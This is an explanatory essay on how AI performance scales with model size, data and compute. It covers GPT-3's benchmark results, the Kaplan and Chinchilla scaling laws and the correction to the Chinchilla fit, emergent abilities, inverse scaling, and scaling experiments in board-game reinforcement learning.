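Accuracy on trivia questions rose with each increase in model size, and the largest model beat a fine-tuned system that could look things up in 21 million documents. Addition barely improved until the model had several billion parameters, then went from 12% to 100% over two increases in model size. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using items chosen because earlier models got them wrong. Seven of the eight models did no better than guessing, and the largest did only slightly better. On a test of whether a word has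 the same meaning in two sentences, the largest model scored 49.4%, where guessing would score 50%.

Claim B therefore holds for average performance across 42 benchmarks, which rose steadily with model size, but not for every task within the range of sizes that OpenAI tested. The results from models with up to 6.7 billion parameters gave little reason to expect perfect addition from the largest model.

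The arithmetic results also test Branwen's argument that a large enough network will replace memorised answers with a method. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, so the model could not have memorised most of its answers. Its mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like errors in calculation. But accuracy fell from 80% on three-digit additions to about 26% with four digits and under 10% with five, so GPT-3 had not yet learned the general method that children learn at school.

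In 2020, GPT-3 was still far from replacing specialised systems on every task. It scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, against 69.0 for a fine-tuned version of Google's much smaller BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On English exams for Chinese high-school pupils it scored 47%, against 90% for the best system. A bug in OpenAI's filter also left some test questions in the training text, though scores on the questions without any overlap were mostly about the same.

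These scores are a poor guide to current models, for which most of the tests are now too easy to be useful. By 2025, as Patel pointed out to Sutton, a language model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the improvement did not require a new model. On the word-meaning test, one user closed half the gap between GPT-3 and fine-tuned systems by writing better prompts. Another technique, chain-of-thought prompting, uses examples that include the intermediate steps of a solution, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits it with bringing out complex reasoning in large models. A score near chance in 2020 therefore showed that GPT-3 failed with a particular prompt, but it may still have had the ability.

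### Where the human knowledge went

With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the existing design and enlarged the network, whereas DeepMind had changed the design of its game-playing systems. GPT-3 is therefore good evidence for claim B but weak evidence for claim A, because human knowledge still came in through the training text.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 210 billion words at 0.7 words per token. *Multimodal Deep Learning* cites an estimate that a young American child hears about 6 million words a year. At that rate, hearing 210 billion words would take 35,000 years. OpenAI's staff also chose which text to emphasize. They cut 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes, keeping pages that resembled texts they considered good. They then weighted the mixture so that training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web text.

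Little human knowledge of language remained elsewhere in the system, with the main exception of the tokeniser, which was made for GPT-2 and split the input text into pieces. The tokeniser seems to have done some harm. GPT-3 could hardly ever spell a reversed word correctly, and in Gwern Branwen's experiments this way of encoding text needlessly hurt performance on a variety of tasks. Brown and colleagues suspect that the tokeniser, which suited English, also contributed to GPT-3 translating into Romanian much worse than earlier systems did.

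Sutton objects to how language models learn, as well as to the amount of human text they use. In his interview with Patel, he argued that they learn what a person did in a given situation and, by implication, that they should do the same. In his view, a system that mimics people learns only to predict what they would say, without acquiring the model of the world that people have. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so reward can be used to detect and correct a system's mistakes. Sutton said that a language model gets no such correction in conversation, because nothing in its design defines the right thing to say.

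Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, fit both series into a short history of AI. David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, which Silver's programs seemed to confirm. They argue that imitating humans can bring a system to a competent human level in many fields but probably not beyond it in the most important ones. New theorems and scientific discoveries are absent from existing text, and the supply of text good enough to improve a strong model is running out. They suggest that a model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that only interacting with the world could have corrected it. They think the field lost a system's ability to discover knowledge for itself when it turned from AlphaZero to language models.

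They also concede that reinforcement learning had succeeded in simulations with one precisely defined reward but had not extended to open-ended problems. Human text gave language models a breadth that no game-playing system had. This is the strongest reply to the objection, at least for claim C. Text is easy to obtain and covers almost everything people do, and a network can learn from it without anyone writing rules for arithmetic, French or trivia. Each new task then needs far fewer labelled examples. BERT's fine-tuning on SuperGLUE used 125,000, while GPT-3 had 32 for each of the eight tasks, or 256 in all, and scored slightly higher.

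So the total human knowledge in the system rose, while the amount people had to supply for each task fell. GPT-3 therefore fails the standard set for claim A, which requires the total to fall. The amount supplied per task matters more for judging how quickly AI might spread to new tasks, provided that people have already written about them.

Patel also replied to Sutton that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess. Without one, the model would rarely get anything right and so would have nothing to learn from by trial and error. Sutton was unconvinced because, in his experience, researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. But Silver and Sutton's own best example, DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, supports Patel's argument. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.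 Experiments with reinforcement learning have tested the separate question of whether a system can learn to reason without any human examples.

### The sceptical reading of 2020

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, responded to GPT-3 within days with a post entitled *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 was the real advance because it first showed what a much larger Transformer could do, and that GPT-3 only showed the same thing at a larger scale and still did only moderately well on SuperGLUE.

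The post's best argument is about the examples in the prompt. OpenAI gave GPT-3 50 solved sums before each new one, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could add that the first 49 had not. Perhaps the model could already add, and the examples only indicated which task to do. Or perhaps it could work out an unfamiliar formal system from examples, which would be astonishing in a text predictor. Testing it on fake arithmetics, in which the plus sign means something else, would help show which explanation is right.

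OpenAI's figures point towards the first explanation for addition. The largest model got 77% of two-digit sums right with no examples, 99.6% with one and 100% with 50. The cycled letters seem different, because performance kept improving well beyond the first example. Brown and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and think that tasks lie along a range, from translation, which the model must have learned in pretraining, to invented puzzles, which it may learn from the prompt itself.

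The argument in the comments was about whether larger models would keep improving. nostalgebraist read the paper's graphs as showing that performance on many individual tasks had levelled off well below that of the fine-tuned systems, and that results on others were too noisy to show any trend. A commenter, dxu, replied that a flat line might come before a sudden rise, as it had in arithmetic, and listed eight tasks where this seemed to have happened. Several of those rises looked like noise to nostalgebraist. Each curve had only eight points, too few to settle the disagreement. Later models passed these tests, which supports dxu's view, but their developers had changed the training as well as the size, so their success does not prove that size alone would have been enough.

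In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticisms, including the complaint that OpenAI's talk of "meta-learning" had confused people, but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable. Nostalgebraist also admitted to a larger misjudgement, having thought it obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice when a few days spent preparing a dataset would give better results. Then OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through prompts, which completely surprised nostalgebraist.

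Gwern Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that disappointment was the common reaction to GPT-3 in May 2020 and that within six months researchers were explaining how they had expected its success. By 2022, Branwen could name whole areas of research that had more or less died out because a general model did the job, such as designing systems to rewrite text in another style. Fine-tuning survived, as nostalgebraist had expected, but its purpose changed. For InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned a general model to follow all kinds of instructions, so that users could give it a new task in plain language.

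Brown and colleagues at OpenAI enlarged a language model more than a hundredfold to make GPT-3, but they wrote that scaling up prediction alone would probably hit limits, because the loss gives every token equal weight and because useful assistants may need to pursue goals as well as predict text. They proposed adding reinforcement learning, objectives learned from people, and images.

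## Experiments on size in text and images

OpenAI made GPT-3 very large, and trained it on little text for its size, because of experiments its researchers had published four months earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained a wide range of smaller language models and found that the loss fell along a predictable curve as the models grew. Experiments of this kind are the most direct evidence for claim B.

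### Kaplan's scaling laws

The researchers start with one design of network and one body of text. They train many models that differ only in their number of parameters, the amount of text or the compute spent, and measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. Then they plot loss against size with both axes logarithmic. If the points fall on a straight line, the relationship is a power law,

L = (x₀/x)^α

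where x is the quantity that varies, x₀ is a constant, and the exponent α is the steepness of the line. Under a power law, each doubling of x cuts the loss by the same percentage. A set of cheap runs can therefore predict an expensive one, provided that the line stays straight.

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted three laws, each of which applies when the other quantities are not holding the model back:

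| What varies | Fitted loss | Range over which it held | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | a millionfold | 5.1% lower loss |
| Tokens of text, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | more than a hundredfold | 6.4% lower loss |
| Compute, C, spent in the best way | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | a hundred-millionfold | 3.4% lower loss |

Compute here is in petaflop/s-days. One of these is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

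These gains per doubling are small, but people were impressed by how regular they were and how little else seemed to matter. With the number of parameters fixed, the team varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A network with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The models had trained only on web pages, but their loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with their loss on web text.

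Changing the proportions of these networks made little difference, but they were all Transformers, and the choice of architecture did matter. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running memory forward. LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size but fell behind on later words, where the model has more context to use. Researchers therefore had to find a good design before they could largely ignore its proportions.

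### What GPT-3's curve predicts

GPT-3 tested the extrapolation. Brown and colleagues plotted its eight versions together with six much smaller models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The power law continued over another hundredfold increase in compute with only slight departures. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, give the fitted curve, which simplifies to

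L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, so its predicted loss is 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048, or about 1.73. With a thousand times more compute, the formula gives 2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048, or about 1.24, which is 28% lower. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 10%, and halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much compute.

Gwern Branwen did the same calculation in *The Scaling Hypothesis* and added that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. That can't be right if the curve is right, since GPT-3 did not use anything like two million times GPT-2's compute. The explanation seems to be a mix-up of units. Branwen started from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and took the logarithm to base 2. That gives 3.32 bits. But GPT-3's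 1.73 is in nats, the unit that comes from natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or 2.30, and Kaplan's law for a model with 1.5 billion parameters also gives 2.30. The fall was therefore about 25%. (Perplexity did come close to halving, from 10 to about 5.7.)

The correction slightly strengthens Branwen's argument. Branwen asked what new abilities another fall of about 30% in the loss might bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a fall of 50%. In consistent units, the next thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by a little more than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

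The argument is weakest in assuming that the curve continues to a loss of 1.24. The curve must flatten eventually, because no human or machine could predict every next word, so the loss has a minimum above zero. Kaplan and colleagues had also estimated where their own scaling laws would break down. Their recipe put most additional compute into larger networks and increased the amount of text slowly. Eventually, the loss predicted from compute would be lower than the loss their law for text allowed. The two predictions met at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, though the team warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 was already close to that point, and a loss of 1.24 is far beyond it.

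### Hoffmann's correction

Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between network size and text turned out to be wrong. With ten times the compute, they advised making the network 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and trained most of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, even one with 530 billion parameters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They found that size and text should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger.

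Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Engineers lower it gradually during training, which helps reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and judged shorter training by the loss partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so the loss was worse than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. This made training on less text look less effective than it is, which Hoffmann and colleagues thought contributed to the advice to use most of the compute for larger models.

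Later studies found other causes of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues did not count a network's embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. Their smallest model, with 768 counted parameters, must have had hundreds of thousands more in this table. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces part of the disagreement to this choice. Porian and colleagues, also in 2024, traced it to how the earlier team counted parameters and compute, how long it took to raise the learning rate at the start of each run, and settings it did not tune separately for each model size. They found that lowering the learning rate during training was not essential to explaining the disagreement.

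Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula with three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because some of the text is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Enlarging the network shrinks only the second term.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's recent model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. It averaged 65.1% on 62 varied tasks from BIG-bench, against Gopher's 54.4%. It did worse than Gopher on only four tasks in each set, and about half of those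 involved mathematics or formal argument. The models also differed in their tokeniser and training method, but these differences were small compared with those in size and data.

Chinchilla's success suggests that Gopher, a larger model, had trained too little. DeepMind's report on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), had found that it performed noticeably worse than predicted by a power law fitted to smaller models in the same family. The report left open whether the power law had failed at that size or Gopher had needed more training.

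### The dispute over the fit

The formula had a flaw that was reported two years later. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot. The published constants fitted these runs badly and implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

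One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed the cause. The program that fitted the curve had stopped too early because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up. Rounding in the published figures made matters worse. The corrected fit is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, and that this made no meaningful difference to the ratio. So the practical advice has held up well. The estimate of E has held up less well, since it moved from 1.69 to 1.82 once someone fixed the arithmetic.

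Putting three models into the corrected formula shows what each of them lacked:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

(GPT-3's 2.01 is not comparable with the earlier 1.73, because the formula describes DeepMind's text and tokeniser.)

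According to the formula, if OpenAI had made GPT-3 infinitely large and trained it on the same amount of text, its loss would have been only 0.06 lower. Claim B, that a general network gets steadily better as it grows, therefore needs the condition that its training data grow too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was. These results are consistent with Sutton's claim about compute, but not with the slogan that bigger networks are what counts, since a model a quarter of Gopher's size outperformed it with the same compute.

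Developers now often train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer than the formula recommends.

### Images, video and mathematics

Text might have been a special case. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues, a team that overlapped with Kaplan's, published an early test of whether the same laws hold for other kinds of data. They trained Transformers to predict the next piece of an image, a video, a picture with its caption, or a computer-generated mathematics problem. The design hardly changed from one to the next, except that images, video and mathematics worked best with networks that were deeper for their width. In every case the loss followed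 a power law down towards a floor:

| Data | Estimated floor | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Text (GPT-3) | none fitted | 0.048 |

Text seems to improve much more slowly than the other data largely because of how the curves were fitted. For the other data, the exponent describes how fast the loss approaches its floor, the part that can never go away. For text, the team could not yet estimate a floor, so the exponent describes the whole loss. The corrected Hoffmann formula includes a floor for text, and if compute is divided in the best way, the loss above it falls with an exponent of αβ/(α + β). This is 0.348 × 0.366 / 0.714, or about 0.18, which is close to the figures for small images and mathematics.

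This is good evidence that claim B extends beyond language, and later work has added to it. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) reports power laws for the loss of a coarse-to-fine image generator and for the share of image tokens it predicts wrongly. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) again finds approximate power laws for ordinary language models.

In a side experiment, Henighan's team fine-tuned networks that had learned to generate small images so that they could recognise objects. Larger networks kept getting better at recognition, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost reached its floor. The last small reductions in loss evidently reflected useful knowledge.

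The other experiment is less encouraging for claim C. The team tested the mathematics models on problems harder than any in their training. Larger models did better on these, but only as far as they also did better on familiar problems. Two models with the same score on familiar problems did about equally well on the harder ones, whatever their size. These were small models trained on narrow, artificial problems, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems can do in mathematics. It does show that models can follow a clean scaling law and still have a weakness that the law doesn't measure.

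### How far the curves can be trusted

The GPT-3 forecast was one success, made by a laboratory that could afford careful preparation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues examined how well such forecasts work in general in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the performance of models with up to 268 million.

Tuning settings such as the learning rate mattered most. No scaling law was visible when only 4 or 16 combinations of settings were tried at each size. The law appeared with 64 combinations, and with 256 it predicted the larger models' results accurately. Small models were more sensitive to these settings: 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Badly tuned small models can therefore hide a real scaling law or suggest a false one, which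 may be why other researchers have found so many published scaling laws hard to reproduce.

Even the well-tuned laws held for only about one order of magnitude in model size. Since text grows along with the model, that is nearly two orders of magnitude in compute, or about as far as GPT-3 went beyond Kaplan's models. To see what happens further out, Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data and then drifted apart, because each sample gave a different value for the floor. The floor matters little while the loss is well above it, but it determines almost all of the predicted loss at much larger scales. The correction to Hoffmann's formula shows the same problem in much larger models. It moved the floor, E, by 0.12, which is twice the loss that the formula attributes to GPT-3's limited size.

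The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible formula, whose curve can bend from one straight section into another with a different slope, or even turn upwards when a model trains too long on too little data. Across a varied set of tasks, it predicted held-out results considerably more accurately than Hoffmann's formula. But no formula can reliably predict a bend that begins beyond the largest model anyone has trained, because the existing data show no sign of it.

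Branwen's thousandfold extrapolation went further than the evidence available in 2020 could support, though nothing in that evidence contradicted it. Forecasts are much better supported when they extend compute by a factor of ten or a hundred and keep the same design and kind of text.

### Why a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory of why their scaling laws held. This matters for claim C because an unexplained curve gives no reason to expect the same curve in robotics or biology. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, two of which lead to different expectations about other domains.

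The physicist Yasaman Bahri, with Kaplan and others, developed an explanation based on the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent features on which the right answer depends. Suppose that a network with N parameters divides all possible inputs into about N small cells and gives one answer for each. Halving the width of the cells in every direction takes 2^d times as many cells, where d is the number of features. That is four times as many with two features and about a million times as many with twenty. The width of a cell therefore shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the loss is proportional to some power k of the width, it falls as N^(−k/d), so it improves more slowly with network size when there are more features.

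Henighan's images fit this theory. The same photographs contained more detail to account for at higher resolutions, and the exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.10. If this theory is right, enlarging a network should work well for problems that depend on a few features and poorly for problems that depend on many. Built-in knowledge could also change the exponent if it reduces the number of features left to learn, which experiments in physics have examined directly.

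Eric Michaud and colleagues instead propose a "quantization model," in which predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills and a network learns the most useful first. A network with room for the first n skills fails on the rest. If the k-th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+α), adding up the frequencies of the missing skills gives a loss proportional to n^−α, which is a power law. In this model, the loss curve looks smooth because it averages over thousands of small jumps, each from learning one skill.

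Branwen had described the same process informally in 2020. A network that predicts text one character at a time first learns that some letters are more common than others, which cuts its loss from 8 bits per character to about 5. Then it learns words and punctuation, and after that which words tend to occur together. Much later it learns to keep pronouns consistent. Readers easily notice when "he" and "she" are confused, but getting them right lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character because the choice comes up rarely. Remembering that someone in a story has died lowers it far less. If this is right, the abilities people care about most come late in training and barely reduce the loss.

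The skills theory suggests focusing on rare cases in other domains. A self-driving car spends most of its time on ordinary roads, so more of the same data would teach it about unusual accidents very slowly. Deliberately collecting examples of such accidents might help more than enlarging the network. Under this theory, a network of any size would fail to learn a skill that its training data never required.

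Both theories produce power laws, so a power law isn't evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ more for individual abilities. Most abilities should improve gradually if a network divides its inputs more finely, but some should appear suddenly if it picks up skills one by one.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

GPT-3's performance on two-digit addition jumped when the model only doubled in size, so the ability seems to have appeared suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected many such cases in 2022 and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. These cases worryingly implied that nobody could have predicted the abilities by studying the smaller models.

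Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps often come from how researchers score answers. Suppose that an answer has five parts and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each part right half the time will score 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If it improves to 90% on each part, it will score 59%. Steady improvement on each part can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score. When researchers gave partial credit, or measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

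A rough calculation shows how far this goes towards explaining GPT-3's sums. If each answer has two digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy on a single digit is the square root of the score:

| Model size | Whole answer correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 21% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 34% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 74% |
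| 175 billion | 100% | 100% |

The smaller models' early progress becomes visible, which supports Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. But the largest jump, between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, remains. In a review of later studies, Lourie and colleagues similarly conclude that a well-chosen measure removes some of the irregularity, but not all of it. And the strict score is the right one for many purposes, because a skill can grow smoothly but become useful suddenly. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one serious bug may not run.

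### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Performance on some tasks falls as models grow. Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and published the results in 2023, calling the effect inverse scaling. One winning task asked the model to complete a famous saying with a different ending. Larger models had memorised the saying better, which lowers loss on ordinary text but made them more likely to ignore the instruction and recite the original. Wei and colleagues then tested still larger models and found that performance on several of the contest's tasks recovered, giving a U-shaped curve.

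TruthfulQA, which introduced a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, reported in 2021 that larger models were often less truthful, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that Chinchilla gave 43.6% correct answers without examples, against Gopher's 29.5%, and took this to mean that modelling the training text better can make a model more truthful. The comparison doesn't quite refute the earlier finding, since Chinchilla is also the smaller model, but it does show that a lower loss need not make a model less truthful.

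A prompt that hurts a small model can help a large one, so testing only small models can mislead. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues found that adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%.

Larger models generally do better, but these exceptions are common enough to make forecasts about a particular task risky. In an earlier study, Lourie and colleagues found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

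### From loss to task scores

To forecast a model's abilities, researchers first predict its loss from its size and training, then predict its task score from that loss. Scaling laws make the first step fairly dependable for moderate extrapolations. The second step is harder, but it works better than the irregular task curves might suggest, as long as the training text stays the same. Lourie and colleagues cite research in which models with equal loss had equal abilities even when they differed in size, architecture and tokeniser. They checked this on several simple tests with two versions of the Transformer, and all the models followed the same trend.

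This explains why laboratories can use loss to choose between designs. If one design reaches a given loss with less compute, it should also reach the corresponding abilities with less compute, even if no one knows yet what those abilities are. But this relationship doesn't hold when the training text changes. Two models can have the same loss and different abilities if one was trained on more computer code. Since developers changed the text from one generation of models to the next, a single curve from loss to ability cannot fit them all.

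The size of a fall in loss is also a poor guide to how useful it will be. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.03 (little more than 1%) lower than Gopher's, but its MMLU score was more than seven points higher. Competitive forecasters had expected the best model to score 57% in June 2022 and 63% a year later, and Chinchilla beat both figures in March 2022. Much of what people wanted to know about future AI depended on this second step, from loss to usefulness, and they had no law for it.

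Scores may also stop improving at different levels on different tasks. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that every task has a ceiling that depends on how far the input determines the right answer. A model can in principle reach a perfect score when writing a formal proof or a fully specified program, but not when asked for a good short story, because the request doesn't settle what the reader will like and even a larger model would have to guess. Giving the model more information, such as by letting it look things up, raises the ceiling if the missing information exists. Majumdar compared published test results and found that leading models bunched near a perfect score on several mathematics tests, but well below it on most writing tests. Inconsistent grading of the writing could produce the same pattern. If Majumdar is right, however, enlarging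 a network will raise its scores much further on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that depend on taste.

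## Experiments on size in reinforcement learning

The scaling laws for text describe networks that learn to predict the next token. AlphaZero learned from wins and losses instead, and size might affect such a system quite differently. DeepMind's game programs provide little evidence on this because their networks hardly grew, but other researchers have since trained similar networks at a range of sizes.

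Claim B is harder to test in reinforcement learning than in text. A text model learns from a fixed dataset, so researchers can compare models of every size on the same passages. A reinforcement learner produces its own data by acting, and a stronger player reaches positions that a weaker one never reaches. A network's size therefore affects its training data as well as how much it learns.

Reward is also a less regular measure than loss. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a video game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more. A curve fitted to points would therefore reflect the game's scoring as much as the player's progress.

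In two-player games, Elo ratings avoid this problem. A player with strength γ has a rating of r = 400 × log₁₀ γ, and player A's expected score against player B is γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B). If strength is proportional to size or compute raised to the power α, each tenfold increase in size or compute adds 400α rating points. So if ratings plotted against the logarithm of compute form a straight line, strength follows a power law in compute.

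### Board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style players of Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. At each board size, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the best rating by about 500 points, until play was close to perfect. A player with twice its opponent's compute could therefore expect to win about 70% of games.

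In Hex, each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The increase was regular enough that experiments on small boards, which took little compute, could predict the results on larger ones. But a harder problem can quickly use up the benefit of a good scaling law. If the factor of seven held from 9 × 9 to the 19 × 19 of a Go board, perfect play would take nearly 300 million times as much compute. Nobody has tested Hex on boards that large, and a program can beat every human without playing perfectly.

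Jones also found that a player given ten times the training compute could play equally well with about 15 times less search during a game. Extra training therefore saves compute overall for a program that will play many games, whereas more search may take less compute for one that will play only a few.

Jones enlarged the networks and the compute together. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, separated the two in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. They trained simple networks with between 4 and 256 neurons in each layer, six times at each size, and played the resulting agents against each other:

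| | Connect Four | Pentago | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent for parameters, with ample training | 0.88 | 0.87 | Twice the parameters: expected score of about 65% |
| Exponent for compute, with the best size of network | 0.55 | 0.55 | Twice the compute: expected score of about 59% |
| Exponent for the best size as compute grows | 0.62 | 0.63 | Ten times the compute: a network about 4 times larger |

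The trend continued until the players were nearly perfect. The two games gave almost the same exponents, even though Connect Four offers at most seven moves per turn and Pentago up to 288. Larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions. This is good evidence for claim B in self-play, at least in small games. The compute exponent is well below the value of about 1.3 that Neumann and Gros calculate for Hex, and they don't know why. Jones made the Hex networks deeper as well as wider, which may have helped.

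When they extended their curve to DeepMind's programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fell far below it. If the curve applies to Go and chess, DeepMind could have built stronger players with the same training compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger. It may well not apply, since DeepMind's networks had a different architecture and played much more complicated games. There was also a practical reason to keep the networks small, because a program with a large network takes longer to evaluate each position and can examine fewer of them in the time allowed. In a test that gave every Connect Four player the same compute per move, strength stopped rising steadily once the networks became large enough.

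### Larger networks that played worse

Neumann and Gros also tested networks on Oware, an African game in which players move seeds between pits and capture them. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell, leaving the largest networks significantly weaker than smaller ones. A large network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so the decline must have come from the training.

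At first they suspected the input format, which gave the number of seeds in each pit instead of a grid of yes-or-no values. They had seen the same failure in a toy problem and fixed it there by bringing back AlphaGo Zero's contest between old and new networks, which DeepMind had dropped for AlphaZero. The contest may have been more necessary than it seemed.

Two years later, Neumann and Gros (2024) gave a fuller explanation in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. They found the same reversal in Checkers and counted how often each position came up in play. In most of their games, the frequencies followed Zipf's law, which also describes words in a language. Under this law, the n-th most common position comes up about 1/n as often as the most common one. The law arises because games branch. Every game starts from the same position, many share the first few moves, and almost none share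 the twentieth.

The networks learned common positions best, which fits the theory of Eric Michaud and colleagues that a network learns the most frequently useful skills first. In Connect Four, the common positions are openings, so the networks judged openings more accurately than the easy positions near the end of the game, even though openings are the hardest to solve by calculation.

In Oware and Checkers, some endings are common as well as openings, because players remove pieces as they go and many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. The larger Oware networks evaluated these endings more accurately than the small ones did, but evaluated openings less accurately. The loss outweighs the gain, because a short search can solve an ending but not an opening. The largest network had learned the openings early in training and later forgot them. Neumann and Gros suggest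 that the value of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, while an ending that is already decided keeps the same value. Learning more endings may therefore have displaced what the network had learned about openings.

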